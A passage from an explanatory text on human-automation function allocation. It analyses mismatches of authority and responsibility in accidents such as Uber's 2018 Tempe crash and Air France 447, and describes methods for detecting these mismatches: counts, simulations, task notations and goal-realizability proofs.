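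In the redesign that the US regulator described in 2019, MCAS cannot operate if the two sensors differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It loses its authority when its information can no longer be relied on, much as HAVEit's car withdrew a mode when its sensors degraded.

### Responsibility without ability

On the evening of 18 March 2018 a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The operator in the driver's seat had to watch the road and the system, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, log unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency.

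The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's data and camera footage.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian about 350 feet ahead and the software classifies her as a vehicle. The car is travelling at 44 mph |
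| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification switches between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 1.5 | The software plans to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision with a bicycle. Steering around it is no longer possible, and the software begins to withhold braking |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The software stops withholding braking, sounds an alarm and begins a gradual slowdown |
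| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The software failed to predict the pedestrian's path because each time it changed its classification of her, it treated her as a new object with no history of movement. It could predict that she would cross where there was no crosswalk only if it consistently tracked her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

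Uber's engineers deliberately withheld the braking because they worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. They defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of what the brakes could do, or for a very abrupt onset of braking. In an emergency, the software waited one second while it rechecked the hazard. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the software did not alert her when it began. If braking within the limits could still prevent a collision after the wait, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

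The operator therefore had to do any emergency braking beyond those limits, but the car gave her no signal for when to begin. At 43 mph, the car travelled about 19 metres during the one-second delay.

The investigators concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the collision. The pedestrian came into a driver's normal field of view when the car left a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. The operator had the training, the permission and enough time to brake, so on a narrow reading of ability there was no mismatch.

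The operator lacked the attention needed to monitor the car. The investigators wrote that people get worse at monitoring automation the less often it fails. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. Phone records show that she was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the camera shows her looking down for nearly a third of it. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

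The operator bears some responsibility for what followed, because watching television is a choice. Uber banned phones in its test cars, and she could have left hers in her bag. As with the drunk driver, the relevant ability is the one she had beforehand. But Uber was relying on every operator to stay attentive on every shift, and it had evidence that some did not. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its managers identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, and they retrained nine and dismissed nine. The true number may have been higher, since managers rarely checked the videos, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation.

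Uber had also made the operator's job harder. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and another to log events on a laptop. The company then gave both tasks to one operator with a simpler tablet so that it could put more cars on the road. This removed a colleague who could have helped watch the road and might have objected to the operator's use of a phone.

The board named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It also listed as contributing causes the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

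Anyone who had compared Uber's operating procedures with the description of its braking design before the crash would have seen the mismatch. The procedures made the operator responsible for intervening in emergencies, and the design relied on her to do so without an alert. Nobody at Uber had the job of making this comparison. The company had no formal safety plan, and its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also its safety manager.

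### Unclear or competing authority

Engineers at Uber and Volvo had already dealt with a different mismatch in the same car. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. If it had run at the same time as Uber's software, both could have sent commands to the brakes, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between them. The two systems' radars also used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals. The engineers therefore made the Volvo system switch off whenever Uber's software was driving.

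That ended the conflict over the brakes, but no automated system took over all the braking that the Volvo system would have done. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real results might have been worse. But in a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research, a standard car of the same model also either missed a dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it. Uber could have resolved the conflict before the crash, as it did afterwards by moving its radars to another frequency and working with Volvo to decide which system should have priority in which circumstances.

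This is the clearest example in the record of designers finding a mismatch before deployment. It also shows the risk of fixing one mismatch at a time, because the easiest way to end a dispute over authority is to remove one of the parties, and that also removes any abilities only that party had.

When the rules don't settle whose instruction takes priority, the people on the spot have to decide. On 1 July 2002, above the German town of Überlingen, a controller told the crew of a Russian airliner to descend while the aircraft's own collision-avoidance system told them to climb. They followed the controller. The crew of a cargo aircraft on a crossing path also descended, as their system instructed, and the two aircraft collided, killing 71 people. German investigators found that the rules for using such systems, which were in place before the flights, were incomplete and partly contradictory.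 There were other causes as well. The controller was covering two workstations, and maintenance had disabled part of his warning equipment.

Authority can also be clearly assigned in a design but become invisible in use. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes the loss of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and without reliable readings the flight computers handed control to the pilots and withdrew the protections that normally prevent a stall. One of the two junior pilots at the controls raised the nose by pulling back on his stick, which is the opposite of what a stall requires. At one point, one pilot was pushing forward while the other was pulling back, and because the Airbus sticks do not move together, neither could feel what the other was doing.

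The stall warning made things worse. It stopped when the angle of the wings became extreme, because the computer treated the reading as invalid. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The aircraft hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze, killing all 228 people on board.

Crews have a spoken procedure for handing over control, and nothing suggests that it was ambiguous, but the sticks gave the pilots no way to feel that they had stopped following it. Comparing the procedure with the specification for the sticks could have exposed this problem. It would not have prevented the icing, which Airbus already knew about and was addressing by replacing the tubes, or given the junior pilots more experience of flying by hand. The French investigators attributed the accident to a combination of such factors and to the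 crew's responses.

### Control without responsibility

The people with the most influence over an accident may be far from where it happens. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, managers had known for weeks that a pipe kept clogging, and they chose to keep the reactor running. Early on 28 March 1979, maintenance workers trying to clear the pipe cut off the flow of cooling water through one of the plant's two circuits by accident. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve then stuck open and coolant drained away. A backup supply failed because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier.

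The operators made things much worse by shutting off the emergency pumps, which had started automatically, because they thought there was too much water in the system. They made this mistake partly because no instrument in the control room directly showed the water level they needed to know, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. More than 16 hours passed without adequate cooling, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

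Elish argues that the operators lacked the information or authority to correct the problem. Lack of information is the better explanation, because they had enough authority to override an automatic safety system, which is how they did the damage. Before the plant opened, a reviewer could have compared the operators' emergency tasks with the control-room instruments and noticed that one task depended on a quantity no instrument displayed.

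Many other people had shaped the operators' situation. Designers had chosen the instruments, managers had tolerated the faulty pipe and told workers to cut corners when testing valves, and regulators had paid little attention to maintenance at plants. Yet less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline, and newspapers used that phrase to mean error by the operators. A presidential commission later described systemic problems at the plant, but still wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

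The mismatch here is mostly in retrospective responsibility. People looked first at the control room when they asked who had caused the accident, although nobody had formally excused the designers or managers in advance.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish called this pattern a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had only limited control over what the system did. The operator thus protects the technology's reputation, rather than being protected by the technology.

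She distinguishes a moral crumple zone from ordinary scapegoating, in which someone picks a convenient person to blame. A moral crumple zone can form without anyone intending it, because the rules leave nowhere else for the blame to go. Her example is the certification of autopilots. Under the US standards she cites, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it does, and a pilot who has been watching screens for hours takes over badly, no certified part has failed, so the failure can only be the pilot's. A separate US rule makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation. The wording of that rule stayed the same for decades while computers took over more of the flying.

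The early reaction to the Tempe crash was similar. Within days the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault, but did not rule out charges against the operator. The board published its preliminary findings about the software and the disabled Volvo system two months later. Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they would not charge the company, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

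The NTSB does not assign blame, and its statement of probable cause lists the operator's inattention first. But all six of its recommendations, which went to the federal road-safety agency, the state of Arizona, an association of vehicle administrators and Uber, concerned how organisations should manage tests of automated vehicles. Someone trying to prevent another crash can reasonably focus on different causes than someone looking for a culprit.

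Elish cites the Therac-25 as an automated system whose failure did not produce a moral crumple zone. This computerised radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. When a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error indicating that it had not, so the technician delivered more. Newspapers blamed the computer. The accidents became public only about two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Patients' reports of pain were also the technicians' only sign that anything was wrong.

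The contrast suggests that operators are most likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and public and they had some chance to intervene. A designer who adds a human monitor to a system creates that chance, and so may create someone to blame, whether or not the monitor makes the system safer.

Elish draws on a handful of famous accidents and the American press coverage of them. She writes about perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Her cases show that the pattern occurs, but experiments on blame are better suited to measuring its strength. The concept also needs to be applied carefully, because an operator in a moral crumple zone may still have done something wrong, as the Tempe operator did by watching television.

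### What hindsight does to the evidence

All of these mismatches are easy to see now. One of Woods and colleagues' basic premises is that knowing the outcome biases people's judgement of the decisions that led to it. Their book opens with a parable about a man who enters the wrong number into a machine and blows it up. Some people blame him. Others, whom the parable calls enlightened, blame the managers and designers who created the conditions for the mistake. Then someone in the crowd points out that the enlightened people are judging in hindsight. The managers ask how anyone can know that the proposed fixes would be worth their enormous cost, and the enlightened people are not sure what to answer.

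Mismatched systems can run for a long time without harming anyone. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Those trips did not all test the same design, since the cars had carried two people until a few months earlier and the software kept changing, but they show how much uneventful experience a company can build up. An Uber manager who worried about inattentive operators in February 2018 would have had to argue against that record.

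The Lion Air aircraft made two consecutive flights with the same faulty sensor and the same undisclosed software. The first crew landed, but the second flight crashed. If the aircraft had been taken out of service for repair after the first flight, an analyst could have counted that flight as evidence for Boeing's assumption that pilots would cope.

The choice of cases adds to the problem. People investigate systems in depth after terrible accidents, but nobody has counted the mismatched systems that never had an accident, or the accidents in systems where ability, authority, control and responsibility agreed. Without those counts, we can't tell how much a mismatch raises the risk. A team that treated every mismatch as an emergency might spend most of its effort on harmless ones.

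The five categories are also flexible enough that an analyst who already knows a system failed will nearly always find a mismatch in it. The 737 MAX can be classed as authority without ability, based on the software, or as responsibility without ability, based on the pilots. Whether the Tempe operator was able to brake depends on whether ability includes staying attentive through a long, boring shift.

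Evidence from before the accident is the best protection against hindsight bias. The question about the single sensor dates from 2015, Uber's records of operators using phones end the month before the crash, and the engineers who switched off Volvo's automatic braking knew about the conflict at the time. Hindsight cannot have produced these facts, but it does affect which facts investigators pick out. The question about the sensor was one of a great many that people asked while Boeing was developing the aircraft, and most of the others came to nothing.

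The cases are stronger evidence about how a mismatch causes harm. The Tempe data show that the software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then withheld braking for one second to give the operator time to act, without alerting the operator. Simulations can test what would have changed the result, though some reveal more than others. Uber reran the crash with its software from September 2018, which identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. But that version had better perception and prediction and also no longer withheld braking. The better perception alone might have saved the pedestrian, even if the operator's task had stayed the same. Volvo's simulation is more informative about the mismatch because it assumed no response from the driver and restored emergency braking to a system that was capable of it.

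These cases don't show how often a mismatch leads to an accident. To estimate that, an analyst would need good records of cases where a mismatched system got into trouble and someone rescued it, and such records are often poor. After the first of the two Lion Air flights, the crew did not log that the stall warning had shaken the control column continuously, or that they had needed the runaway-stabiliser checklist to land.

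## Counting mismatches and simulating the work they create

The simplest way to check for mismatches is with a table. A design team lists every function the system has to perform, with who carries it out and who is responsible for the result, and counts the rows in which the two differ. The team can do this before anyone has built a display or written any software, because it needs only the function allocation and the assigned responsibilities.

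A row with two names may be ordinary delegation rather than a fault, as when a captain answers for a landing that the co-pilot flies. But every such row creates monitoring work for the person who answers for the result. If that person has no permission to step in, they are in Woods's double bind. If they have permission but not enough time or information, they have responsibility without ability. The team can use the count to decide where to look for these problems.

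### Four ways to fly one approach

Engineers at Georgia Tech developed this count for NASA under an agreement that ran from 2006 to 2010. The final report, Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck Automation*, applies it to a Boeing 747-400 descending into Los Angeles.

The study compares four allocations of work. In the highly automated one, instructions from air traffic control go straight into the flight computer, which manages the route and the descent. In the mostly automated one, the pilot receives the instructions and programs them into the computer. In the mixed one, the computer follows the route over the ground while the pilot sets target altitudes and speeds on a panel. In the mostly manual one, the pilot also sets the heading, and the autopilot only holds the targets.

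The table shows who executes each function. The last two rows give the number of mismatches under two different assumptions about responsibility.

| Function | Highly automated | Mostly automated | Mixed | Mostly manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation |
| Vertical speed | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation |
| Airspeed | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation |
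| Waypoints | Automation | Automation | Automation | Pilot |
| Vertical profile | Automation | Automation | Pilot | Pilot |
| Communication with air traffic control | Automation | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot |
| Flaps and landing gear, flight information, checklists, alerts (four functions) | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot |
| **Mismatches if the autopilot answers for the first three functions** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
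| **Mismatches if the pilot answers for everything** | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Johnson reports the first set of counts, in which each step towards automation adds one mismatch and, with it, some checking. For example, when the computer receives air traffic control's instructions, the pilot has to confirm that the data arrived correctly, which isn't necessary when the pilot receives the instructions directly.

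### Where the zero comes from

The autopilot holds the heading, vertical speed and airspeed in all four allocations, including the mostly manual one. That allocation scores zero only because Johnson assumed that an autopilot certified for these basic tasks could count as responsible for them.

Anyone who holds that only people can be responsible has to put a person or a company in those three rows. Under the US rule that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, the name would be the pilot's, and every count would rise by three. A team could name the autopilot's manufacturer instead. The two names in each row would still differ, but a manufacturer cannot watch every flight, so these mismatches would not produce the monitoring that the count is meant to reveal.

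The simulated pilot monitors these functions anyway. Even in the mostly manual allocation, the pilot's tasks include monitoring the heading and the descent airspeed. The study counts this as ordinary monitoring rather than monitoring caused by a mismatch, so the assumption about certified autopilots mainly affects how the work is classified.

The count also depends on how much each row covers. In the mostly manual allocation, the table lists the pilot as controlling the waypoints, although the automation still calculates the distance to the next one and determines the phase of flight. If a team gave those calculations their own row and held the pilot responsible for them, it would find another mismatch. If it merged heading, vertical speed and airspeed into a single function called "flying", the higher set of counts would fall by two.

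The ranking of the four allocations is more reliable than the counts themselves. The most automated design has three more mismatches than the most manual one, no matter who is held responsible for the autopilot. A team can therefore use the count to compare designs, as long as it applies the same rows and the same rule about responsibility to each, but it shouldn't treat a count of zero as a pass.

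### How the simulation works

The count gives every mismatch the same weight, but one might require a single check during a flight while another requires a check every few seconds, perhaps just when the pilot is lowering the landing gear. The Georgia Tech team built a simulation framework, Work Models that Compute, to find out when the work arises.

A model in this framework consists mainly of resources and actions. A resource is one piece of information about the situation, such as the current airspeed or the target altitude. An action is a piece of work that one agent, human or machine, performs at one moment. Each action reads some resources and changes others. For example, when an autopilot controls the airspeed, it reads the target speed and changes the actual speed. The pilot updates the target in a separate action.

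For each action, the modeller records who executes it, who is responsible for its outcome, how long it takes, what priority it has and when it is next due. The software keeps the actions in a list ordered by due time. It runs the first action, calculates when that action is next due and puts it back in the list. It repeats this with whichever action is now first until the simulated aircraft reaches the end of its approach.

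The due time can depend on the flight itself. For a pilot who plans ahead, Johnson schedules the next check on the aircraft's progress towards a waypoint with this formula:

time until next check = distance to next waypoint ÷ maximum airspeed

At a maximum airspeed of 400 knots, the next check is due in three minutes when the aircraft is 20 nautical miles from the waypoint, and in 45 seconds when it is 5 nautical miles away. The checks therefore become more frequent as the aircraft nears the waypoint, when the pilot may also have other things to do.

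The framework describes the work separately from the agents, so a modeller can reassign an action without rewriting it. The modeller can also limit how many actions a simulated human handles at once. If a new action would exceed the limit, the simulated human postpones or interrupts something less important and returns to it later.

In the NASA study, the modellers wrote the monitoring actions for each allocation by hand. By 2015 the software could add them automatically, creating one whenever one agent executed an action and another was responsible for it. This matters for a check at design time because plans seldom include monitoring. In practice, it arises when the responsible person realises that they should monitor something.

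### 360 simulated approaches

Each simulated flight started at 31,000 feet, about 30 nautical miles before the planned start of the descent, and ended 150 feet above sea level on the final approach. Johnson combined the four allocations with three patterns of pilot behaviour, three workload limits and ten versions of events. One version was uneventful. Of the other nine, three had a late clearance to descend, three had an unexpected change of route and three had an unexpected tailwind. This made 360 flights, 90 for each allocation.

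The patterns of behaviour determined how much the pilot monitored. A pilot in the opportunistic mode dealt only with immediate needs. A tactical pilot made routine checks, and a strategic pilot also looked for problems that might arise later. The workload limits were 3, 7 and 50 simultaneous actions, and the last was effectively no limit.

The two allocations with the most mismatches also produced the most monitoring caused by mismatches. Tactical and strategic pilots did the same amount of this monitoring, while opportunistic pilots and pilots who reached their workload limit dropped it. The workload limits reduced overall monitoring in all four allocations, especially in the more automated ones, which relied on it most.

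This result partly reflects the assumptions built into the simulation. The modellers had defined an opportunistic pilot as one who monitors only the altitude and the descent airspeed. They had also given most monitoring a lower priority than hands-on work, so the simulated pilot dropped it first when busy. The simulation shows how much checking a design would lose if pilots behaved this way, but it is not evidence that they do.

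The model also leaves out the loss of attention to quiet displays that Bainbridge described. A simulated tactical pilot with plenty of spare capacity keeps making every check until the end of the flight. The simulation can therefore show where overload would make the pilot miss checks, but it would probably make a long, uneventful shift look safe.

The number of mismatches predicted total workload poorly. The table below shows the average number of pilot actions per flight with effectively no workload limit.

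| Allocation | Mismatches | Pilot actions per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | 3 | 543 |
| Mostly automated | 2 | 544 |
| Mixed | 1 | 902 |
| Mostly manual | 0 | 773 |

The mixed allocation kept the pilot busiest because the pilot had to manage the descent by hand and also monitor the computer as it followed the route. In the two more automated allocations, the pilot had fewer actions, but most of them were monitoring, and they tended to last longer. Johnson found no statistically significant difference in the total time the actions took between the highly automated and the mostly manual allocation.

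The design with the fewest mismatches did not always perform best, either. The two more manual allocations did better when the clearance to descend came late. In the more automated ones, the computer capped the descent rate at a preset limit, which the modellers assumed the pilot would not notice. The time the aircraft spent more than 400 feet from its planned vertical profile was then 40% to 50% longer. Strategic pilots partly made up for this by slowing down when they saw that the clearance was late, so they broke fewer altitude and speed restrictions.

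With a tailwind, the more automated allocations did better. The computer constantly adjusted the aircraft's path, while a tactical pilot did so only once a minute. In these allocations, the automation also interrupted the pilot's checklists and briefings only about once every five flights, compared with about once per flight in the more manual ones.

A team that only minimised mismatches would have chosen the mostly manual allocation and given up these advantages. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014), a later journal paper on the same measures, therefore recommends examining the measures together and looking for trade-offs. Mismatches are one of its eight topics, which also include workload, interruptions and mission performance.

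Johnson proposed another measure, which counts how many times two agents try to set the same resource. It could help reveal competing authority, which a table with a single name in each "who executes" cell can hide. In a model of the Tempe test car with both braking systems switched on, both would have been trying to set the brakes. The NASA study did not report this count for its own flights.

### Three aircraft and one controller

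The cockpit study considered only how much work to give the machine. In air traffic control, designers must also choose how to divide work between people, because future procedures could move some of it from the controller on the ground to the crews in the air. Ijtsma and colleagues simulated three aircraft approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, one from the west and two from the east, which had to merge into one stream. In a variation, the crew of the aircraft from the west asked to land first, as a medical flight might, and the other two aircraft had to follow.

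The model's four agents were three flight crews and one controller. The researchers had them all act immediately and without mistakes so that any excessive demand would come from the allocation itself rather than from poor training or slow reactions.

They divided the work into eight blocks and defined five patterns for sharing them between air and ground. The first pattern gives all the work to the controller, the next three give the crews progressively more, and the fifth gives the crews everything. Execution and responsibility can each follow any of the five patterns, which makes 25 combinations. The table shows one of them worked out by hand, with the fourth pattern for execution and the second for responsibility.

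| Block of work | Executes | Responsible | Monitoring created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical profile control | Crew | Crew | None |
| Aircraft configuration | Crew | Crew | None |
| Lateral control | Crew | Crew | None |
| Speed control | Crew | Controller | Controller monitors crew |
| Lateral profile management | Crew | Controller | Controller monitors crew |
| Vertical profile management | Controller | Controller | None |
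| Speed management | Controller | Controller | None |
| Unusual situations | Controller | Controller | None |

This combination has two mismatches, and both require the controller to monitor the crews. Swapping the two patterns also produces two mismatches, but the controller then executes speed control and lateral profile management while the crews are responsible for them, so the crews have to monitor the controller. A team therefore needs to record who has to monitor whom as well as the number of mismatches.

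The same arithmetic applies to all 25 combinations. The five that use the same pattern for execution and responsibility have no mismatches. The two in which one side executes everything and the other is responsible for everything have the most, with eight each.

The simulation also shows when the work occurs. In one run, the controller's workload peaked between 350 and 480 seconds, and bursts of heavy monitoring began at 100, 180 and 480 seconds. The paper's text and the graph's caption identify different combinations for this run, so it illustrates the simulation's output but isn't reliable evidence about a particular allocation.

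Across all the combinations, Ijtsma and colleagues found that the total demand on an agent depended more on who was responsible for the work than on who executed it. For example, if the controller hands speed control to the crews but remains responsible for it, every action the crews take gives the controller a monitoring action, so the controller has as many things to do as before. The controller's load falls only if responsibility for speed control also moves to the crews.

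That calculation depends on the rule that the responsible agent checks every action as soon as it happens. A controller who checked one action in ten would gain much more from delegating. The monitoring actions were also placeholders, which recorded that a check was due but did not model what it involved. The rule on its own treats execution and responsibility alike, since an agent has to attend to every block that it performs or is responsible for. The paper does not explain why responsibility had the larger effect, so the same may not hold in other operations.

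The runs also recorded each time an agent needed information that another agent had set. Splitting the execution evenly between air and ground produced many of these transfers, because the two sides had to coordinate. An agent that did everything itself needed few. Mismatches added more transfers because of the monitoring they required. A designer can use this record to see what data the controller's screen will have to show, and when, before the screen is designed.

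### What the simulations have been tested against

Johnson describes the results as a validation of the measures, but in a limited sense. The team collected known problems with automation from earlier research, such as people remaining responsible for functions they had handed to a machine, and checked whether these problems appeared in the measures when the model ran. They did, so the measures respond to the right things inside the model, but this does not establish that a design with a bad score will cause trouble for real pilots.

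The simulated autopilot came from earlier studies with human participants, which had validated its behaviour. The simulated pilot was cruder. It stayed in one mode for the whole flight and never forgot a task it had put off. Each action counted as one unit of load because the team had no data on how demanding each action was. The modellers also had to write the pilot's responses in advance, which made it hard to represent a truly unexpected event.

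Johnson recommended comparing the results with human trials or real operations. The 2014 paper states that observers can take the same measures in either setting, so the comparison is feasible. Pilots could fly the four allocations in a cockpit simulator while researchers record how many of the predicted checks the pilots make. Such a comparison is the most important evidence still missing, because the method's value depends on whether the predicted monitoring resembles what pilots do.

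IJtsma, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Demonstration of the 'Work Models that Compute' Simulation Framework for Objective Function Allocation*, report uses of the framework in air traffic management and spacecraft operations, and an extension to teams of people and robots. These applications show that the framework can describe many kinds of work, but not that it can predict how well people will do it.

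Building a model has some value even without such a test. *Work models that compute to describe multiagent concepts of operation*, a journal paper about the framework, notes that running a model helps check whether the description of an operation is complete and accurate. If the written plan has a pilot acting on a new clearance but doesn't specify who enters it, the modeller has to notice the gap to make the simulation run.

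The automatic monitoring rule can also conceal a problem. Suppose a remotely piloted aircraft loses its data link and follows a stored emergency route. The remote pilot is still responsible for the flight, so the software adds a monitoring action. With error-free agents, the simulated pilot performs it, although a real pilot would have nothing to monitor. If the modeller notices this and deletes the action, the pilot's workload falls and the design looks better. The team should instead record the action as impossible, because a responsibility the pilot can't fulfil is a much more serious mismatch than one that only keeps the pilot busy.

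### Task models that record authority and responsibility

Both the count and the simulation require a written record of who is responsible for each task. Bouzekri, Canny and colleagues (2019), in *Using Task Descriptions with Explicit Representation of Allocation of Functions, Authority and Responsibility*, reviewed existing design methods and found that most focus on who does what, and that none offered a precise way to describe how a person and a system share authority or responsibility. They therefore added one to HAMSTERS, a notation that breaks a goal down into a tree of smaller tasks.

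In this version, each role has its own tree, whether a person or a program fills it. Events connect the trees. For example, when the program displays options, this triggers the user's task of reading them. A crown marks a task that carries the right to make a decision. A pair of scales marks a task whose performer is responsible for a result, and arrows link that task to the expected and actual results.

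The researchers demonstrated the notation on a game in which two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9. The first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. In one version, the program suggests a number and the player either confirms it or asks for another. The scales appear on the player's task of confirming the right number and the program's task of processing the confirmation correctly. If the wrong number ends up on the board, a designer can compare the expected and actual results to see whether the player misclicked or the program failed. If the player misclicked, the designer might make the buttons larger.

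Bouzekri and colleagues also used the three concepts to examine a well-known scale with ten levels of automation. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. Contrary to their expectation, authority did not pass steadily from the human to the computer. By their reading, the computer has all the authority at level 7, shares some at level 8, where the human can ask for information, and has all of it again at level 9. A customer who orders "level 7 automation" has therefore not specified what the human and the computer are each allowed to do.

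Their reading of level 6, where the human has a limited time to veto an action before the computer carries it out, raises the same problem as the certified autopilot. They assign responsibility to the human if the human vetoes the action and to the computer otherwise. After an accident, though, an investigator would probably ask why the human let the action go ahead. A team that accepted their reading would record no mismatch for the human, however short the time allowed.

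The rule for placing the scales can also hide mismatches. The scales go on tasks that set the expected result or affect the actual one, so the diagram would not show the responsibility of someone who has to answer for a result but performs no task that affects it. That was roughly the position of the sub-postmasters whose contracts made them liable for false losses that Horizon reported. A team would have to add such duties from contracts, manuals and laws, and then look for people who have a duty but no matching task.

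Palanque's 2025 paper *A Groupware and Automation Design Perspective on HumanS-AutomationS Teaming* describes a related framework called RCRAFT, which records resources, control transitions, responsibility, authority, and the division of functions and tasks. The control transitions show who may take control, hand it over or share it. They are a useful addition because the simple table assumes that the allocation stays fixed. Palanque notes that one party may release control without deciding who gets it next. A designer could recognise this as a possible control deficit, in which nobody has control.

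The framework assigns authority to whoever can influence the situation, which is closer to what Flemisch's group called control, and at least partial accountability to anyone who influences an expected result. The difference matters in one of Palanque's examples, where Microsoft Word automatically changes "hsi", an abbreviation for human-system integration, to "his". Word influences the text, so the framework would count it as partly accountable, but the writer has to notice the error, correct it and explain it to an annoyed reader.

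Bouzekri and colleagues left a method for analysing their diagrams to future work, and Palanque wrote a position paper drawing on experience with aircraft cockpits. Neither tested whether these notations help designers find mismatches they would otherwise have missed.

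## Proving from a specification that a responsible agent can act

Requirements engineers, who specify what a system must do before anyone builds it, can test for duties that the responsible party could not carry out, such as the remote pilot's duty to monitor an aircraft that has lost its data link. For each duty, they list what the responsible party would need to observe and influence, and check whether the design allows it.

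Letier and van Lamsweerde (2002), in *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*, formalized this test. They call every active part of a system an agent, whether it is a person, a program or a sensor. An agent monitors the variables it can read and controls the variables it can set. Any number of agents may monitor a variable, but only one may control it. Describing Uber's test car this way would have exposed the conflict between its two braking systems, because both would have been listed as controlling the same variable.

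A goal is a condition on variables over time. One of the paper's examples comes from a hospital ward:

pulse outside safe range ⇒ eventually, a nurse attends the patient

The arrow means that whenever the left side is true, the right side has to follow. An agent responsible for a goal must behave so that the goal always holds.

A goal is realizable by an agent if the agent could meet it by following some rule of behaviour. The rule may use only values that the agent has monitored or controlled up to that moment, and it may set only variables that the agent controls. It must also permit everything that the goal permits, which excludes blanket policies. For example, a mine's pump controller that can't read the water level could satisfy "the pump is on whenever the water is high" by never turning the pump off. Letier and van Lamsweerde class this goal as unrealizable, because the controller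 can meet it only by being more restrictive than the goal requires. Woods's physician similarly avoids the computer's mistakes by rejecting all its advice.

### Repairing a goal on a hospital ward

If the designers make the ward's monitoring software responsible for the nurse goal, the check fails twice. The software can't read a patient's pulse directly, and it can't send a nurse to the bed.

To fix the second problem, the designers insert a milestone between the two sides of the goal:

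pulse outside safe range ⇒ eventually, an alarm for the patient's bed

alarm for the patient's bed ⇒ eventually, a nurse attends the patient

The software controls the alarm, so it can be responsible for the first of these goals, and the nurse is responsible for the second. To fix the other problem, the designers give the software a record of each patient's pulse and add a goal that the record must match the real pulse, which a sensor can be responsible for. The software now has to raise an alarm when the recorded pulse leaves the safe range, and it can read and set everything it needs to do this.

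Both goals still have one fault, the word "eventually". A nurse who has not come yet may still come later, so no delay violates either goal. Letier and van Lamsweerde also count this as a cause of unrealizability, although they give no deadline in the ward example. The designers would have to add one, such as two minutes.

The paper proves that a goal is unrealizable by an agent if and only if at least one of five causes applies. A reviewer can therefore check for these five causes instead of examining every possible behaviour of the agent.

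| Cause | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot monitor something the goal depends on | Ambulance dispatch software cannot see where the ambulances are | Add a sensor or an accurate record, or split the goal |
| The agent cannot control something the goal requires it to set | The software cannot drive an ambulance to an incident | Split the goal, so that the software issues an order and the crew carries it out |
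| The goal depends on the future | A gate must be open if no train will be on the crossing for a given time | Relax the goal, or anticipate the event from something the agent can already read |
| Outside conditions can make the goal impossible | No ambulance is available near the incident | Allow an exception, or make someone responsible for keeping an ambulance near every location |
| The goal has no deadline | An alarm must sound eventually | Add a time limit |

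An operator may lack "control" of a variable here because there is no switch for it or because the rules forbid using the switch. Flemisch's group distinguished these two cases. For the check to find responsibility without authority, a team has to leave forbidden actions off the operator's control list.

The result also depends on how the team words the goal. If the goal for the Tempe test car is that the operator brakes whenever the software withholds braking, the check fails, because the software gave no alert when the delay began and the operator could not monitor that variable. If the goal is that the operator brakes whenever there is a pedestrian ahead, the check passes, because the operator can see the road and press the pedal. Adding an alert would let the first version pass too, but the delay lasted only one second, and the five questions don't cover whether a person can react that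 fast.

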